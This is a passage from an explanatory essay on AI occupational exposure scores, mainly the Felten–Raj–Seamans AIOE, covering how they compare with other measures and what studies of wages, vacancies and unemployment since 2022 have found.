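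A broad policy's weakness is that it spends money on many people who turn out not to need it. The authors accept targeted help later, once the evidence shows who needs it. This objection applies least to their proposals on job mobility, because making it easier to change jobs helps workers whichever occupations shrink.

In his 2024 talk, Seamans said he expected AI to create some jobs and destroy others, but mostly to change existing ones, as computers and the internet had done. He also pointed to experiments in which less experienced workers gained more from AI. Occupational scores can't capture this difference because novices and veterans in the same job get the same score.

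### Raj's own public statements

Raj has said less about the scores in public comments than in the joint papers. In October 2023, he told CNBC that "highly-skilled jobs may be more affected than others", according to the copy of the article published by NECN, a New England news channel. This is close to the papers' conclusion, and "affected" could mean either helped or harmed.

Wharton Human-AI Research's *‘AI exposure’ is the new buzz term* (2023), a notice of the CNBC article posted on October 27, repeats the headline's description of "exposure" as a way to soften talk about job losses. The article itself says that researchers are not trying to hide the threat and that the effect on many jobs is still unclear. The article's account fits Raj and his coauthors better than the headline does, because they had used the word in its neutral sense since well before ChatGPT.

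Raj was talking more about education by July 30, 2025, when the Wharton podcast This Week in Business released *How AI Is Reshaping Work and Higher Learning*. According to the programme's summary, he discussed how AI is transforming job roles and challenging traditional degrees, and how students and teachers have to rethink which skills to develop. A longer, undated description from the podcast, probably of the same episode, adds that tasks are shifting within jobs and that companies are still working out how to reorganise around AI.

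The longer description also mentions a shift in education toward skills "less susceptible to automation". The exposure scores cannot identify such skills, so any advice about them would need other evidence. Raj also recommended that people use AI tools directly, which he considers essential for both researchers and workers to understand the tools' impact.

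## How the scores have been used and tested

Researchers, like CNBC in its October 2023 headline, sometimes fail to distinguish exposure from job loss. In *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal rank occupations by their 2021 AIOE scores and call those at the top the "most exposed to AI-driven disruption". The AIOE does not distinguish between AI disrupting an occupation and AI helping the people who work in it.

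Researchers often pick the AIOE for practical reasons. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, chose it as their main measure from five available for their August 2025 study because Felten and colleagues had published scores for abilities and industries as well as occupations. The ability scores made it easier to convert O*NET's occupation codes into those used in the government's household survey. The Federal Reserve's 2025 note on college graduates also reuses the scores. It compares majors by the jobs that graduates hold, so a highly exposed major is one that tends to lead to highly exposed occupations.

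### Agreement with other measures

Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors built the best-known alternative, which they first circulated in 2023. They started from tasks and asked whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. Human annotators and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, each sorted the tasks into groups. If an occupation has $n$ tasks, of which a model alone could speed up $n_1$ and a model with extra software or image tools could speed up another $n_2$, its exposure is

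$$\beta = \frac{n_1 + 0.5\,n_2}{n}$$

An occupation with 20 tasks, 8 in the first group and 6 in the second, would score 0.55. Unlike an AIOE score, this number can be read directly as a weighted share of tasks.

In the review *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) matched this measure and several others to the same list of occupations and correlated each with the logarithm of median pay. One of the other measures came from Gmyrek and colleagues, who had ChatGPT rate the tasks in an international classification of occupations.

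| Measure | Correlation with pay | First on its list |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Data entry keyers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | −0.07 | Concierges |
| Webb | 0.27 | Marine engineers |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 | Genetic counselors |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 | Survey researchers |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | 0.28 | Data entry keyers |

The reviewers' table dates the Felten measure to 2018, but the top occupations and the accompanying text show that it is the 2021 AIOE. Of all the measures the reviewers tested, it has the strongest positive correlation with pay, at 0.54, but exposure still accounts for only about 29 percent of the variation in pay between occupations.

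The AIOE and Eloundou's ratings are similar across 22 broad occupational groups. Both give high scores to business and finance, computing, and education, so the high position of teachers is not just a product of scoring by abilities. This agreement does not hold for individual occupations, and the two top-five lists have no job in common. Eloundou's top five includes interpreters and writers, which rank 78th and 138th on the language-modeling AIOE. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues average the measures, data entry keyers rank first and computer programmers fourth, but these jobs rank 343rd and 180th on the language-modeling AIOE.

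That average mixes measures of replacement with measures of exposure, so it isn't a neutral standard. But the disagreements are where one would expect. Someone rating a data entry keyer's tasks sees that most of the job is typing in data and that software can do it, whereas the AIOE also includes the finger speed the job requires.

Agreement between ratings is weak evidence that they are accurate, since people or chatbots supplied the judgments behind most of them. Data on where firms use AI are a better check. According to SIEPR, adoption is concentrated in technology firms and in information-heavy sectors such as finance, and the most common uses are in sales and marketing, IT, strategy, finance and accounting. Eckhardt and Goldschlag report that by mid-2025 about 27 percent of businesses in the information sector used AI to produce goods or services, compared with about 9 percent of all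 businesses.

The prominence of finance and accounting fits the industry ranking well, but heavy use in IT makes programmers' rank of 180th look too low. Surveys of firms cannot test the ranks of university teachers because they record which businesses use AI, not which employees do. The general pattern of higher scores for better-paid work is supported. In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) combined federal employment data with public measurements of AI use and found that people in well-paid jobs requiring more education were more likely to encounter AI at work.

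### The authors' own study of wages and employment

In 2019, Felten, Raj and Seamans tested whether wages and employment had changed differently in exposed occupations than in others. They used a forerunner of the AIOE, the AI Occupational Impact score, which, unlike the AIOE, gave more weight to the applications that had advanced fastest. In the September version of their paper, they report a small average wage gain and no change in employment.

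In *Robots and the workforce*, a blog post about their work, Raj and Seamans report that an occupation one standard deviation higher on the score had 0.41 percent more wage growth. They also split occupations into thirds by how often employers asked for software skills in job advertisements. The figure was 0.61 percent in the top third, and they found no statistically significant relationship in the other two.

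The wage effect has the same direction in both 2019 accounts but the opposite direction in the 2017 draft. The effect is small and changed sign when the researchers improved the measure, so it deserves some caution.

Felten and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that AI benefits workers with complementary skills. They also found that the score was strongly and positively related to both wages and employment among higher-income occupations, and they warned that AI could polarize the labor market. However, software-heavy and well-paid jobs may have done well in the 2010s for other reasons, and an association across occupations can't separate those reasons from the effect of AI.

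Later work has so far given little support to the warning about polarization. In *Artificial intelligence and wage inequality*, Georgieff adapted the 2019 measure to 19 OECD countries and found no indication that AI had affected wage gaps between occupations from 2014 to 2018. He found some evidence of smaller gaps within occupations, as one would expect if AI helps weaker performers catch up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that Baek and Lee found a positive correlation between exposure and employment in South Korea, but it was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for other variables.

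### Fewer vacancies at exposed workplaces

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo used the 2019 version of the score to measure the exposure of establishments rather than occupations. Their data covered nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They counted a firm's postings in one local labor market as an establishment, which gave them more than a million. Each establishment's exposure is the average score of the occupations it advertised for in 2010–12. They compared its postings in those years with its postings in 2016–18, leaving out the information and business services sectors because many firms there sell AI.

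Their model shows why exposure alone does not fix the direction of the effect. Let exposure be the share of an establishment's labor in tasks that AI can now do profitably. If AI fully replaces people in those tasks, employment of other workers, $\ell$, changes by

$$d\ln \ell = \left[-1 + (\varepsilon\rho - 1)\,\pi\right] \times \text{exposure}$$

Here $\pi$ is the average cost saving in the automated tasks, $\rho$ is the share of that saving the firm passes on in lower prices, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly customers respond to price. The −1 is the displacement, and the rest is the extra hiring from growth in sales. As an invented example, suppose that AI takes over 10 percent of the work and cuts the cost of that work by 30 percent, and that the firm passes on the full saving. Employment then falls by 4 percent if $\varepsilon = 3$ and rises by 2 percent if $\varepsilon = 5$. So an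 exposed workplace may hire more people even when AI replaces them task by task.

Establishments whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between finance and mining, posted about 16 percent more advertisements for AI specialists and about 14 percent fewer for other workers. The table gives the change in non-AI vacancies for each of the three exposure measures tested, with standard errors in brackets. The last column compares establishments within the same firm.

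| Measure | No controls | Within the same firm |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues (2019) | −13.8% (4.2) | −4.8% (1.4) |
| Webb | −17.2% (3.7) | −2.2% (0.9) |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | +7.0% (3.1) | +1.0% (1.2) |

The Felten result stayed negative in every specification, while Webb's changed sign in one and the Brynjolfsson measure showed no consistent effect. The results differ because the measures give high scores to different jobs. The Felten score is high for managers, professionals and office staff. Webb's is low for office and sales work, and Brynjolfsson's is high for office and sales work but low for professionals.

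Acemoglu and his co-authors give the Brynjolfsson measure less weight because it predicts AI hiring less reliably and is meant to capture what machine learning might do soon, not what it could already do. These are sensible reasons, but the finding that exposure reduced hiring still depends on the choice of measure, and a reader who trusted the Brynjolfsson measure would not reach it.

The timing supports an AI explanation. With the Felten score, the decline was about 2 percent for 2010–14, indistinguishable from zero, and about 12 percent for 2014–18, when AI hiring grew rapidly. The evidence on employment is weaker. When the four economists converted vacancies into employment, they estimated a fall of 7.2 percent with a standard error of 4.7, too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also note that establishments that hired more AI specialists tended to hire more people overall, probably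 because growing firms do both.

Across whole industries and occupations, they report no detectable effect on employment or wages. However, their estimate of the Felten score's relationship to occupational wage growth from 2010 to 2018 is −0.17 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 0.06. That would normally count as statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the small wage gain that the score's creators found in 2019. With so many estimates in the paper, it may be a chance result, but it is another reason not to rely on that gain.

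### Unemployment since 2022

The vacancy study's data end four years before ChatGPT's release. To study a later period, Eckhardt and Goldschlag divided occupations into fifths by the 2021 AIOE and tracked unemployment in each. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 in the least exposed. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labor force, and they were not moving into less exposed occupations more often than before.

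The other four measures gave broadly similar results, with two small exceptions. Unemployment among the most exposed workers rose relative to everyone else by about 0.2 points with GPT-4's version of the Eloundou ratings, and by about 0.3 with a measure by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had an earlier OpenAI model rate tasks. Both measures use ratings from language models, so they may reflect more accurately what language models can do. The differences are also small enough that they may not be meaningful.

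SIEPR reran the analysis with data into 2026, again using the AIOE. Unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 in the least exposed. Mahoney and his co-authors conclude that the job market is softening in general and that AI is not driving the losses. The change since the earlier study is less reassuring. The gap between the two groups' increases shrank from 0.64 points to 0.08 in about a year, almost entirely because unemployment rose among exposed workers. Those workers also started from a lower rate, so a similar rise in points is a larger proportional increase for them. None of this shows that AI was responsible.

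Studies of young workers do find losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in payroll records that employment fell markedly among early-career workers in exposed occupations, notably software developers and customer service representatives, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. They took their exposure rankings from the Eloundou ratings and Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot Claude, not from the AIOE.

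The choice of measure could matter here. Customer service representatives (163rd) and computer programmers (180th) both fall just outside the top fifth of the 774 occupations ranked by the language-modeling AIOE.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag also looked at young people, and found unemployment rising slowly in both exposed and unexposed occupations. The two findings may be compatible. The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who worked in a café and cannot find a first job as a developer counts as an unemployed café worker. Payroll records would show fewer developers employed.

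It is uncertain whether AI caused the drop. SIEPR points out that interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and that two papers date the fall in hiring to those eight months. Remote work may also have made inexperienced staff less attractive to employers. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for such factors, the decline among young workers became notable only from 2024. AI is a more plausible cause from then on because it was more capable and more widely used.

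Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure by actual use of Claude across 321 occupations. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations relative to the rest, with no detectable change in employment. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But anything else that held back white-collar pay in those years would produce the same pattern.

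### Separating help from replacement

The scores don't indicate the direction of AI's effect, so all these tests have to infer it from outcomes. In 2023, Carlo Pizzinelli and co-authors at the International Monetary Fund tried to account for direction by adjusting the AIOE for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to support a worker instead of taking over. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the adjustment uses O*NET's descriptions of working conditions to identify work in which mistakes have serious consequences and people are unlikely to leave a machine unsupervised. Flying an aeroplane is the standard example.

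The adjustment separates jobs with similar AIOE scores. Judges rank sixth on the AIOE, close to procurement clerks. Software might draft much of a ruling, but a wrong verdict can ruin a life and few societies would let a program decide cases alone, so judges rank lower after the adjustment for complementarity. Procurement clerks have much less of that protection. Pizzinelli and his co-authors found that high earners tend to be in jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity. In a 2024 IMF paper, Cazzaniga and colleagues concluded that income inequality may increase if AI strongly complements high earners.

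The adjustment treats today's rules and habits of supervision as fixed, although cheaper or more reliable AI may change them. It also covers only the worker who gets help from AI, but a different worker may be the one harmed. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled and two less skilled employees. AI takes over a third of the skilled employee's tasks, she uses the time to do the work of one of the others, and the firm lets that less exposed employee go. In a study that compares unemployment by exposure, this would look like a favorable result for exposed occupations.

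Researchers have not settled on one way to measure complementarity. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock look for occupations that have both highly exposed and unexposed tasks. Autor compares patents with what an occupation produces instead of with its tasks. Felten and colleagues deliberately left complementarity out of the AIOE and count this neutrality among its distinguishing features. They never offered the score as a prediction of job losses, so the criticism that it fails to predict them does not apply, but the score also does not help policymakers who need such a prediction.

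Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also object that experts may be too optimistic about AI's progress, which would bias the scores. This applies to the versions before 2021 but not to the AIOE, which uses no estimates of progress. They add that exposure measures ignore the cost of adopting AI and the legal or social obstacles to it. Raj and his coauthors accept much of this. In their blog post, Raj and Seamans listed differences in adoption between organizations, and inequality within occupations, as open questions for research.

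A harder problem is that all these measures describe work as people organize it now. Firms that get the most from a new technology often redesign the process around it, and some tasks disappear without any machine taking them over. If a company lets customers change their own orders online, nobody needs to answer those calls, and a score for how well AI could answer them no longer matters. Pizzinelli's adjustment has the same limitation because it also starts from O*NET's descriptions of existing jobs.
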